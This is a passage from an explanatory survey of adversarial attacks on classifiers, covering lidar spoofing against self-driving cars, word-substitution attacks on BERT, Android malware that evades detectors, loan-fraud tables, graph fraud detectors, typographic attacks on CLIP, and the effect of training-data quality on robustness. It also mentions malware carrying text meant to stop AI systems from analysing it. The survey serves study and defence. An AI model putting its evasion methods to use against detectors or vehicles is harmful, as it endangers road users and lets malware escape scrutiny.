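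An attack that stays within a hearing-based limit can still be audible, because researchers can loosen the limit. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tests limits set 0, 10, 20 and 40 dB above the threshold below which added sound is predicted to be inaudible. At 40 dB, the added sound can have 100 times the amplitude of that threshold.

### Playing the attack aloud

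Sound changes on its way from a speaker to a microphone. The speaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the walls add echoes, and the recogniser may divide the recording into frames at slightly different points. Protopopov applied the idea behind EOT to these changes. He optimised one recording against more than 700 simulated rooms at once, kept its frequencies within the range of ordinary equipment, and shifted its timing at random. He then played each attack ten times through a portable speaker, recorded it on a laptop and counted exact transcriptions.

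| Attack | Weight on the hearing limit (λ) | Exact matches | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulations | 0 | 0 of 10 | 44% |
| All simulations | 0.15 | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| No room simulation | 0.15 | 0 of 10 | 87% |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 1 of 10 | 24% |

Even the best version failed six times out of ten, though on average it got only about one word in eleven wrong. Listeners could still hear the attack as noise. Protopopov had aimed for λ = 1, but each increase in λ took many more steps, and he stopped far short of 1.

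Protopopov was surprised that a stricter hearing limit improved the success rate, but the recording with the stricter limit may have been more robust because it was optimised for longer. His program raised λ only after the attack worked in every simulated room, so it optimised the recording with λ = 0.15 for 11.5 hours and the one without a hearing limit for only one hour. He also tested only one recogniser, to which he had full access, and one pair of devices.

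### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo from an object 20 metres away returns after about 133 billionths of a second. The sensor combines many measurements into a cloud of points, which a detector searches for cars and people. An attacker can send other pulses to add false points or mask real echoes.

Adding false points to LiDAR data does not necessarily make driving software detect an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that, in experiments with the driving software Baidu Apollo, replaying false signals without regard to the detector never produced an obstacle. A real vehicle covered a much wider angle and returned many more points than the false signals did. An attacker who wants the software to detect a nonexistent car therefore has to fool the detector as well as the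 sensor.

An attacker who removes an object from LiDAR readings does not have to imitate anything. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested removal from the roadside against a moving car. Earlier physical tests had been limited to speeds of 5 km/h and distances of 15 metres. Their equipment could follow a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the obstacle, which they give as its braking distance. At 60 km/h, a car covers the 90 metres between those two points in 5.4 seconds.

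Some newer lidars vary the interval between pulses and accept only echoes with the right interval. Pulse fingerprinting, as this is called, was designed to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also blocked most of the pulses in earlier removal attacks. Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack that erased over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, even on a sensor with fingerprinting. Against a moving car, it succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. More elaborate fingerprints would be harder to match, but they need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

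Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware.ai, which failed to detect a mock car and hit it. They ran the removal part of this test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The 60 km/h result therefore shows that the sensor can be blinded at speed, but the evidence that the vehicle then crashes comes from a much slower test.

A confidence threshold gives little protection against attacks that remove an object's points from the sensor data. Without those points, the detector has no object to classify, so it has no low-confidence answer to pass to a person.

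### Resizing and compression

Many systems process an input before classifying it, which can weaken an attack. For example, shrinking a picture by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels removes any change that raises half the pixels in a block and lowers the other half by the same amount. But an attacker who knows that a system resizes its inputs can prepare for it. Athalye and colleagues included rescaling among the transformations in EOT, and their altered pictures still produced the target class in 96.4% of random views.

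Resizing can also create a new vulnerability. Some programs shrink an image by keeping only one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can change just those and control the whole picture that the classifier sees. A person looking at the full-size picture would see mostly the original, because only a sixteenth of its pixels have changed.

Compression rounds off fine detail, which may erase a small change but can also enlarge it. If a program rounds to the nearest ten, changing a value from 14 to 16 changes the result from 10 to 20. Rounding also causes gradient masking, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that gets around this by using an approximate gradient, and it defeated several defences that relied on hiding the true gradient.

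Audio formats such as MP3 discard sounds that listeners are unlikely to hear. A hearing-based attack hides its changes among those sounds, so compression may remove much of it. Denoisers might also help, but many are neural networks with weaknesses of their own. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* examines attacks on four open-source denoisers, including attempts to make the cleaned recording contain a sentence that nobody spoke.

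### Sensor fusion

Self-driving cars usually combine readings from several sensors, a process called sensor fusion, so that one sensor can correct another. How well this protects against attacks depends on the rule for combining the readings. If the car accepts an obstacle only when both camera and lidar detect it, an attacker who wants to create a false obstacle has to fool both, but one who wants to hide a real obstacle has to fool only one. If detection by either sensor is enough, the reverse is true.

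A car can also give more weight to the more confident sensor, but then a confident error can outweigh a correct reading. Suppose the lidar gives a 90% probability that there is an obstacle, and the attacked camera gives a 60% probability that the road is clear. If the car treats the two as independent and adds their logits, the combined probability of an obstacle is still 86%. If the attacker raises the camera's confidence to 99%, the combined probability falls to 8%, and the car classifies the road as clear.

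*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones to see how sensor errors lead to physical harm. To cause harm, an error has to dominate the fusion step and then persist as the system tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans a route. Many attacks that succeed against a single component may therefore never affect how the vehicle moves.

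The later steps can also make an attack more effective. Zhang and colleagues give the example of using lidar spoofing to create a false vehicle. Modern sensors and detectors make it difficult to place one within 5 metres of the car, where it would cause immediate braking. A false vehicle farther away is easier to create, and if it seems to be moving, the car may predict a collision and brake hard. Tracking also helps the attacker by filling in frames where the false vehicle briefly disappears. Zhang and colleagues worked out these paths by hand and tested only some of their proposed attacks, so they identified possible failures but did not measure how often these would occur.

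## What changes with text, software, tables, graphs and mixed inputs?

Words and app permissions are discrete inputs, meaning that each part takes one of a fixed set of values. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1% but cannot replace "dull" with a word that is 1% different, and an app either asks for permission to send text messages or does not. Of the five properties that shape attacks on images and sound, the two that change most here are how finely the values can vary and which changes leave the meaning intact.

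### What replaces the gradient

A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes with those numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding, so an attacker with white-box access could take a PGD step from the embedding of "dull". But the step would almost certainly end at a point that isn't any word's embedding, and the attacker can only submit words.

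The gradient can still help him choose a replacement. If a is the embedding of the current word and b is that of a candidate, the swap changes the loss by roughly

(b − a) · ∇L

The attacker can compute this estimate for every word in the vocabulary and try the best few candidates. The estimate is often poor because swapping one word for another is a large change, so he has to run the classifier on each altered text.

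An attacker cannot try every combination of word replacements. Ten words with 50 possible replacements each give about 10¹⁷ versions of the text, so in practice attackers rank the words by importance and change them one at a time.

### Replacing words

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works this way. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients.

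1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct class falls.
2. Starting with the most important word, he collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings.
3. He drops candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, according to a separate model.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted class, he picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise he keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most and moves on to the next word.

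Suppose a classifier labels the review "a dull and lifeless film" negative with 96% confidence. Deleting "dull" lowers that to 70%, deleting "lifeless" lowers it to 88%, and deleting "film" barely changes it. The attacker therefore starts by replacing "dull". "Boring" gives 97%, "tedious" 94% and "muted" 62%, so he keeps "muted". He then replaces "lifeless" with "inanimate", and the classifier labels "a muted and inanimate film" positive with 65% confidence. To get the wrong label with 95% confidence, he would have to replace more words, and each replacement could move the review further from its original meaning.

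Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers often adapt into a classifier. On short film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop came from ranking the words to choose which ones to replace, since replacing the same share at random lowered accuracy only to 68.3%. The altered texts fooled other models less often than many image attacks do. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the long film reviews that had fooled an older network.

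### Do the edits change the meaning?

Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 film-review sentences and the versions altered to fool the older network, to check that the true class had stayed the same. The labels matched for 92% of the pairs. In one pair, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" reversed the network's classification.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a very different figure. They showed raters the changed word within a short fragment and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. For TextFooler, only 24% of the replacements scored above "somewhat agree" on average. An attack usually replaces several words, so they estimated the share of attacks in which every replacement is acceptable as

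Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q = 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being acceptable, and one that replaces three has a 1.4% chance. Across the four attacks they studied, they estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successes did not preserve the meaning. The formula treats replacements as independent, which they acknowledge is untrue, although they expect the error to favour the attacks.

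The two results are compatible because the raters answered different questions. Someone may reject "muted" as a substitute for "dull" and still recognise a bad review. A sentiment classifier only has to get the label right, so the 92% figure is more relevant to it. Hauser and colleagues' figure is more relevant when exact wording matters, as in a contract. Both papers concern BERT and its predecessors, so they provide little evidence about current language models.

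Attack success also depends heavily on how loosely the tester defines a synonym. When Hauser and colleagues required a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement, the success rate of one attack, BERT-Attack, fell from 93% to 50% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and that of another, BAE, fell from 32% to 0.4%.

They also defended BERT by training it on texts with randomly replaced words. To classify a text, the defended model made eight randomly altered copies of it and added up their logits. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90.5% to 4.4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An attacker who accounted for the random replacements during the search, as EOT does for camera angles, might do better.

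### Programs that still have to run

Many malware detectors use a feature mapping φ to summarize a program z as a list of numbers, x = φ(z). For Drebin, a widely studied Android detector, the list records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. An attacker who knows the detector's weights can easily work out which entries to change, but also needs a working app that produces the new list, and such an app may not exist.

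*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to change the program automatically. The changed program must still do its original job and look plausible to an analyst, and the changes must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

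Meeting these conditions usually changes other entries in the list. To add a call to a harmless-looking function, for example, the attacker may also have to import the library it belongs to. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η. If δ is the change he wanted and T is what he does to the program, the detector receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a logit of 2 for "malicious", or 88% confidence. The attacker finds a change δ that should lower the logit by 5, to −3, so that the detector classifies the app as "harmless" with 95% confidence. But the code added to make this change has side effects that raise the logit by 1.5. The real app therefore has a logit of −1.5, and the detector's confidence in "harmless" is only 82%.

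Pierazzi and colleagues show that a working program can never produce a more confident error than the best one an attacker could get by changing the feature list directly. If the attacker starts from a weaker error, the side effects of modifying the program may help or hurt the attack. They also prove that an attack on the feature list always carries over to a real input when the attacker can set every feature freely. This is possible with image files because any combination of pixel values is a valid picture, which helps explain why researchers find images so convenient to attack.

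Their own attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It only added code, to avoid changing what the malware did. When the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, the attack evaded both Drebin and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app.

Later work casts doubt on how many such apps still work. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that attacks which transplant code often fail when the attacker rebuilds the app, and they include Pierazzi and colleagues' method in that criticism. Earlier tests typically checked only that an app could be installed and opened. Malicious code often runs in the background, so it could stop working without affecting the test result. Scano and colleagues conclude that published success rates were considerably too high. They tested their own attack, which makes smaller edits, by comparing each app's activity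 before and after the changes. It still cut detections by commercial scanners roughly in half.

The largest recent evaluation is *REPLICANT*, by McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026). They trained a program by trial and error to decide which code fragment to add next and when to query the detector. The program was trained on a substitute detector and received only labels from the real one. Across seven Android detectors and three kinds of feature list, it succeeded in 78.8% of attempts on average. Earlier attacks succeeded less often, even with the same fragments. This result should be read with some caution, because REPLICANT also transplants code and treats each fragment's effect on the features as known in advance.

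Adversarial training cut the attack success rate to below 17%, even when the attacker had white-box access. The protection weakened when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the defender had not trained on. Similarly, some image classifiers resist attacks under one kind of perturbation budget but fail under another.

Malware authors have also begun to use plain language to target analysts' tools. In 2026 the security company ESET found malware containing text meant to stop AI systems from analysing it, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

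### Tables with linked fields

A loan application is a row in a table, and a bank can reject an impossible row before any classifier scores it. Some limits apply to a single field, such as an income that cannot be negative. Others link fields together. An applicant cannot have more open credit accounts than total accounts, and the monthly instalment follows from the size of the loan A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

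instalment = A × r × (1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Suppose a credit-scoring model treats a high loan instalment as a sign of risk. For $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is $332. If an attacker writes $300 in that field, it no longer matches the other loan terms. To get a real instalment of $300, he has to borrow about $970 less. He could instead spread the loan over 60 months, which lowers the instalment to $222 but raises the total he repays from about $11,960 to $13,350. He can overstate his income without penalty unless the lender checks it, but he cannot edit his credit bureau record.

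In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules matter. They attacked a small neural network trained on loans from the U.S. lender Lending Club, using a version of PGD that could change each processed field by up to 0.1 (for numerical fields, a tenth of a standard deviation). They counted the changed predictions that came from valid rows and averaged the counts over three runs.

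| How the attack handled the rules | Valid changed predictions | Share of changed predictions that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them, with invalid rows discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| Recalculated the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| Also left alone fields the borrower cannot control | 2,832.3 | 100% |

The model looks almost safe in the top row because the attack was producing impossible applications. Letting the attacker change fewer fields even raised the number of valid successes, probably because unchanged fields cannot break the other rules.

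The outcome was quite different on IEEE-CIS, a collection of online card payments. There, repairing the categories after each step gave 93.7 valid changed predictions, but restricting the attacker to fields they could plausibly control cut this to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the Lending Club model's reliance on fields that borrowers can influence, whereas much of the useful information in IEEE-CIS lay in fields that only the payment company controls.

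Checking for unusual values did not help on the Lending Club data, because the check pulled in only values more than three standard deviations from the average, and the attack moved values by far less than that. The researchers scored the network by the area under its precision–recall curve, which measures how well it ranks risky loans above safe ones. The attack lowered this score from 0.308 to 0.105, below the roughly 0.2 expected from random ranking. Adversarial training did help, and a network trained this way scored 0.316 under attack.

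FraudBench gives every field the attacker can change the same budget, so it does not capture the difference between a free lie and an expensive loan. A budget based on money would take the form

Σ cᵢ × |δᵢ| ≤ B

where δᵢ is the change to field i, cᵢ is what each unit of change costs the attacker, and B is the most he will spend. He would also stop when the changes cost more than the loan was worth to him. Some of the 2,832 successes might not survive that test.

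### Graphs and neighbours

A graph neural network classifies an account partly by the other accounts it deals with, so an attacker can change the output without altering the account's own record. Besides the calibration attacks that Dang and colleagues studied, an attacker can try to change the predicted class by adding or removing connections or by altering a neighbour's data.

A simple fraud detector might give each account a reading of +1 if its own activity looks suspicious and −1 if it looks normal. It then averages the readings of the account and its direct neighbours and multiplies the result by 6 to get the logit for "fraud". Suppose a fraudster's reading is +1 and its three neighbours' readings are +1, +1 and −1. The average is 0.5 and the logit is 3, so the detector classifies the account as fraud with 95% confidence.

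- If he makes small payments to four normal accounts, the average over all eight accounts falls to −0.25. The detector labels him honest with 82% confidence.
- If he could erase his links to the two suspicious neighbours, the average would be 0 and the two classes would tie.
- If the two suspicious neighbours start to behave normally, the average falls to −0.5. The detector labels him honest with 95% confidence, although neither his own data nor his connections have changed.

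Adding connections is usually the easiest of these, because an attacker can send new payments but can't delete old ones from a bank's records. An account is also easier to attack through its neighbours when it has few of them. In this example, each neighbour accounts for a quarter of the average. If the fraudster had 99 neighbours, changing one of them from +1 to −1 would move the logit by only 0.12. Networks with several layers repeat the averaging, so more distant accounts also have some influence, which shrinks at each step.

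Finding the best combination of connections to change is another discrete search. A graph of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible connections, and there are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose five of them. An attacker with white-box access can treat connections as if they could be partly present, which makes it possible to compute a gradient for each one. The attacker then adds or removes the connection with the most promising gradient and repeats the calculation.

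Many graph models also learn from the same graph that they later classify. A false connection added before training can then affect both what the model learns and the input it later classifies, which makes poisoning and evasion harder to tell apart.

### Models with several inputs

When a system combines inputs, such as a car's camera and lidar, a confident error on one can outweigh a correct reading of another. Suppose a marketplace adds the logits from a listing's photograph and written description, and bans the listing if the total is positive. If the photograph contributes +3 and a cleverly worded description contributes −6, the system allows the listing. Limiting the description's contribution to between −2 and +2 would keep the total at +1 or higher, so the listing would be banned. However, the system would also become worse at catching listings where only the description reveals the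 violation.

One type of input can contain another, as when a picture contains writing. CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, classifies a picture by comparing it with short captions such as "a photo of an apple". It turns the picture and each caption into lists of numbers, measures how similar the picture's list is to each caption's, multiplies the similarities by a large constant and applies softmax. Many pictures on the internet contain writing that matches their captions, so CLIP learned to use visible words as well as objects. In an example of what is called a typographic attack, OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod.

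Invented figures show how the model can make such an error with high confidence. Suppose the picture's similarity is 0.25 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod", and the constant is 100. The logit gap is then 5, and the model assigns "apple" 99.3% confidence. If the note changes the similarities to 0.23 and 0.29, the gap becomes 6 in favor of "iPod", which gets 99.8% confidence. The attacker needs only a pen, not gradients or queries. People can see the note, and it doesn't change what the object is.

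An attacker may also be able to alter both inputs. The attacks on small GPT models in *On Success and Simplicity*, for example, changed a photograph and its caption together. The success rate of a joint attack does not show which change caused the errors. To find out, a tester would have to attack each input with the other unchanged and compare the results with those of the joint attack.

In other systems, the result from one input can stop the system from examining the others. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that first looks for known byte patterns, then classifies the file without running it, and finally runs uncertain files in an isolated environment to watch their behaviour. The last step takes several seconds per file, so the system skips it whenever the file classifier is confident enough. If the cut-off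 for "harmless" is a 5% probability of malware, an attacker can avoid the behaviour test by lowering a file's score from 60% to 4%.

Ponte and colleagues also found no effective tools for attacking the behaviour test, so the confidence threshold can let malware avoid the system's strongest check. They found that attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often. The threshold also sent less data to the later layers during training, so the system needed fewer resources but was less robust.

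### Comparing the inputs

The results below come from different attackers, budgets and ways of counting success, so we cannot use them to rank input types from weakest to strongest.

| Input | What an attacker can change | What limits him | Best recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | Every pixel | Changes must be hard to notice; transfer varies by model | *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026): targeted success above 45% on one model, about 2% on another |
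| Road sign | The sign's surface | Camera angle, light, the car's memory | Wang and colleagues (2024): 28 of 30 set-ups failed on commercial cars |
| Sound | Every sample, or sound played in a room | Human hearing, echoes, equipment | Protopopov (2026): 4 of 10 exact transcriptions when played aloud |
| Lidar | Points within the laser's reach | Aim, distance, pulse fingerprinting | Sato and colleagues (2025): at least 96% removal success until the car was 20 metres away |
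| Text | Words | Meaning and grammar | Hauser and colleagues (2021): 90% success on Yelp reviews with TextFooler, but only about 4% of its successes kept the meaning |
| Software | Added or disguised code | The program must still build and run | McFadden and colleagues (2026): 78.8% average success on Android detectors |
| Table | Fields the attacker controls | Valid ranges, linked fields, cost | Zeng and colleagues (2026): 2,832 valid changed predictions on loans, but 4 on card payments |
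| Graph | Connections and neighbours' data | Records he cannot delete; each neighbour's share of influence | Dang and colleagues (2026): confidence lowered by 0.36 on average with the label unchanged |
| Image with text | Either input, or words inside the picture | How much weight the model gives each input | *On Success and Simplicity* (2026): 69.0% success on GPT-4.1 Nano, 32.9% on GPT-5 Nano |

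## Does better training data make a classifier harder to fool?

Better training data might make a classifier harder to fool even when the attacker changes only the input, but "better" can mean several things. A training set with almost no wrong labels may still lack unusual cases, and an image generator can supply millions of correctly labelled pictures that do not look quite real.

### Measuring quality

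Checking every label by hand is too expensive for a large training set. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, instead look for errors using a classifier's own probabilities:

1. The developer trains a classifier on part of the data and records its probabilities for the rest. He repeats this until every example has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, he sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on examples with that label.
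3. If an example's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, he counts the example as probably belonging there. If several classes pass, he takes the most probable.
4. He uses the counts to estimate how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, removes the likely errors and trains on what remains.

Suppose the thresholds are 90% for "dog" and 60% for "fox". If a picture labelled "dog" scores 65% for "fox" and 25% for "dog", it counts as a mislabelled fox. If a picture labelled "fox" scores 70% for "dog" and 30% for "fox", it does not count as an error, because 70% is low for a class that usually scores 90%. The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others.

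On ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class. The method assumes that the chance of each labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not on the picture. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the errors it flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

Coverage is harder to measure. One indirect measure is the memorisation score, which is how much a model's chance of classifying an example correctly falls if the developer leaves that example out of training. A fall from 98% to 95% means the training set contains plenty of similar examples, while a fall from 95% to 20% means it contains almost none. Duplicates make the set larger without improving coverage, so a million images that include 500,000 copies cover no more cases than the other 500,000 would.

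For synthetic images, the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A fixed image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the real pictures (r) with the synthetic ones (s):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 on real pictures and 4 on synthetic ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better. The formula does not use labels, so swapping every "cat" label with every "dog" label would leave the FID unchanged.

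### Wrong labels

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on ordinary test inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, showed that it can make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and the network has learned that label, it classifies that exact picture as a dog. An attacker can then get a similar picture of a cat misclassified by altering it to match the mislabelled one.

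Their theorem applies to any classifier that fits its training set perfectly. Suppose the data falls into 100 equally common clusters, each containing one class and small enough for an attacker to turn any picture in it into any other. A single wrong label then makes the whole cluster vulnerable. With 10,000 training examples, each cluster gets about 100. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a cluster has no wrong labels with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so about 63% of inputs are vulnerable. With 50,000 examples, each cluster gets about 500, and that probability drops to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is below 1%. In this example, collecting more data with the same error rate makes the classifier easier to fool, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures may stay close to 100%.

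Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on 4,000 images that they made by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted every label. In one version of the experiment, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-error rates, while error under PGD attacks rose steeply. Most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the theorem predicts. The network learned the wrong labels late in training, which may be one reason stopping early improves robustness.

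Adversarial training partly avoids the problem. When the researchers gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, an ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. But about 9,000 images had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly 8,000 of them.

The cluster assumption may not hold for real images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a version of the theorem without it in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, but that version needs far more data. By their rough calculation, it would require over 10⁷⁸⁴ training images to explain an effect that earlier experiments had found on MNIST with 50,000. They also showed that no general theorem can do much better without further assumptions about the data or the model. Something about how networks fit a wrong label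 must therefore spread the damage well beyond that one point. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly concludes, from a more specialised theory, that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true function it is learning is robust.

The harm also depends on where the errors fall. Paleka and Sanyal used a version of CIFAR-10 in which each image's label was the majority choice of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong. A network that fitted them all was almost as robust to PGD as one trained on the original labels, whereas the same rate of random errors did more damage. Random errors were also worse on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which had higher memorisation scores, and few test images lie close to these. In the cluster example, most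 of the wrong labels would be in clusters that hardly any inputs belong to.

Correcting ordinary human mistakes may therefore bring little robustness, and Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough. More detailed labels did help in their experiments. CIFAR-100 sorts its hundred classes into broader groups. A network trained on the hundred classes, with its logits then summed within each group, was harder to fool at every budget than one trained directly on the groups. The broad labels were equally correct, but they did less to make the network learn what distinguishes the animals or objects within a group.

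### How many examples robustness needs

A classifier may also be easy to fool because it has seen too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions around opposite averages. The spread is set so that one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs.

An example with invented numbers shows why one training picture is not enough under attack. Suppose each picture has 10,000 values, which average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 4. The classifier uses the values of one cat picture as its weights. It multiplies each value of a new picture by the matching weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". A new cat scores about 10,000, give or take 1,650, so the classifier is practically never wrong without an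 attack. But each weight is mostly noise, with an average size of 3.3, so an attacker who moves every value by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the total can reduce it by about 16,500, enough to turn "cat" into "dog". Averaging many cat pictures cancels most of the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score much less.

| Pictures averaged | Average size of a weight | Score of a new cat | Attack subtracts | Score after attack |
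|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10,000 | 16,500 | −6,500 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In general, if inputs have d values and the attacker may change each by ε, a number of training examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that any learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples, so a better algorithm would not remove the need for data.

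Whether robustness requires more training examples depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes small changes completely. It needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or white, and an adversarially trained network reached about 90% robust accuracy on it. On new CIFAR-10 images, the equivalent network had about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, roughly 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training images.

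Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. A classifier resists attack on an input if its answer is correct and no permitted change to the input alters that answer, and only the first condition depends on the label. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, therefore used unlabelled images to train for stable answers, and robust accuracy improved on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Lin Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the performance gap between robust and ordinary models.

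### Ambiguous images

If robustness needs more data, throwing half of a training set away should be harmful. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, found that this depends on which half. They measured an example's quality by its learning stability:

s = (number of epochs in which the network classifies the attacked example correctly) / T

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and T is the total number of epochs. An example that the network gets right in 150 of 200 epochs scores 0.75. The ranking of examples was similar across network designs and training methods. The lowest-scoring images mostly looked ambiguous, and after inspecting them, the researchers concluded that they were not simply mislabelled.

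They then removed images from three collections, retrained from scratch each time and attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD, using a budget of 8 out of 255. Removing images at random quickly reduced robustness. When they removed the lowest-scoring images first, they could discard 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet with less than a 1% loss of robustness. When they removed only the very lowest-scoring images from CIFAR-10, the network was slightly more robust than one trained on the whole collection.

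Poor images also caused robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as adversarial training continues. On CIFAR-10, the overfitting disappeared once the researchers removed about 30% of the images.

A training method can also make a weak test misleading. GAIRAT, which puts extra weight on hard images, had a robust accuracy of 59.5% on CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack, compared with 52.1% for plain PGD training. Under the stronger AutoAttack, GAIRAT had 32.3% and plain PGD training had 48.1%, so a developer who tested only with PGD would have chosen the weaker model.

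The quality measure is somewhat circular, since images score low when adversarial training handles them poorly, and the reported result is that adversarial training does better without them. The removal experiments still show that these images contribute little to robustness, which does not follow from the definition alone, but the images do contribute to clean accuracy. An ordinary network trained on the low-scoring half of CIFAR-10 was more accurate than one trained on the high-scoring half, so Dong and colleagues warn against using removal as a defence.

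The same three researchers offer an explanation in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). Adversarial training alters each image but keeps its original label, and after the change that label may no longer fit. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has become ambiguous enough that people would call it a cat only 90% of the time. If the same happens to every picture in the set, training on the label "cat" each time is equivalent to having at least 10% wrong labels. The main term in their lower bound on the share of wrong labels is

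(ε / 2) × (1 − q) × σ / L

where q is the average probability that the original label is right for the unaltered picture. The constants σ and L describe how that probability curves and how fast it can change as the picture changes. The term grows with the budget ε, and it vanishes if every picture is unambiguous (q = 1). This would explain why removing ambiguous pictures stops robust overfitting.

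To test the explanation, the researchers attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and used standard training to fit a network to the fixed results. The network overfitted markedly when the attack could change pixel values by a large amount, such as 16 out of 255. A network trained on images with random noise did not, even when the noise was five times as large, so altering images does not cause this overfitting if their labels still fit. Adversarial training can therefore make labels wrong even if they were all correct at the start. The researchers propose replacing each label with softened probabilities from an adversarially trained network, and report consistent improvements.

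### Synthetic images and the 90% ceiling

Most comparisons of data quality sort existing images, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) controlled quality directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used image generators to make seven synthetic versions of CIFAR-10, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. They then adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million of these images. With rare exceptions, they used each image only once per network, so the results do not show how removing duplicates would affect robustness.

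They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

loss = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

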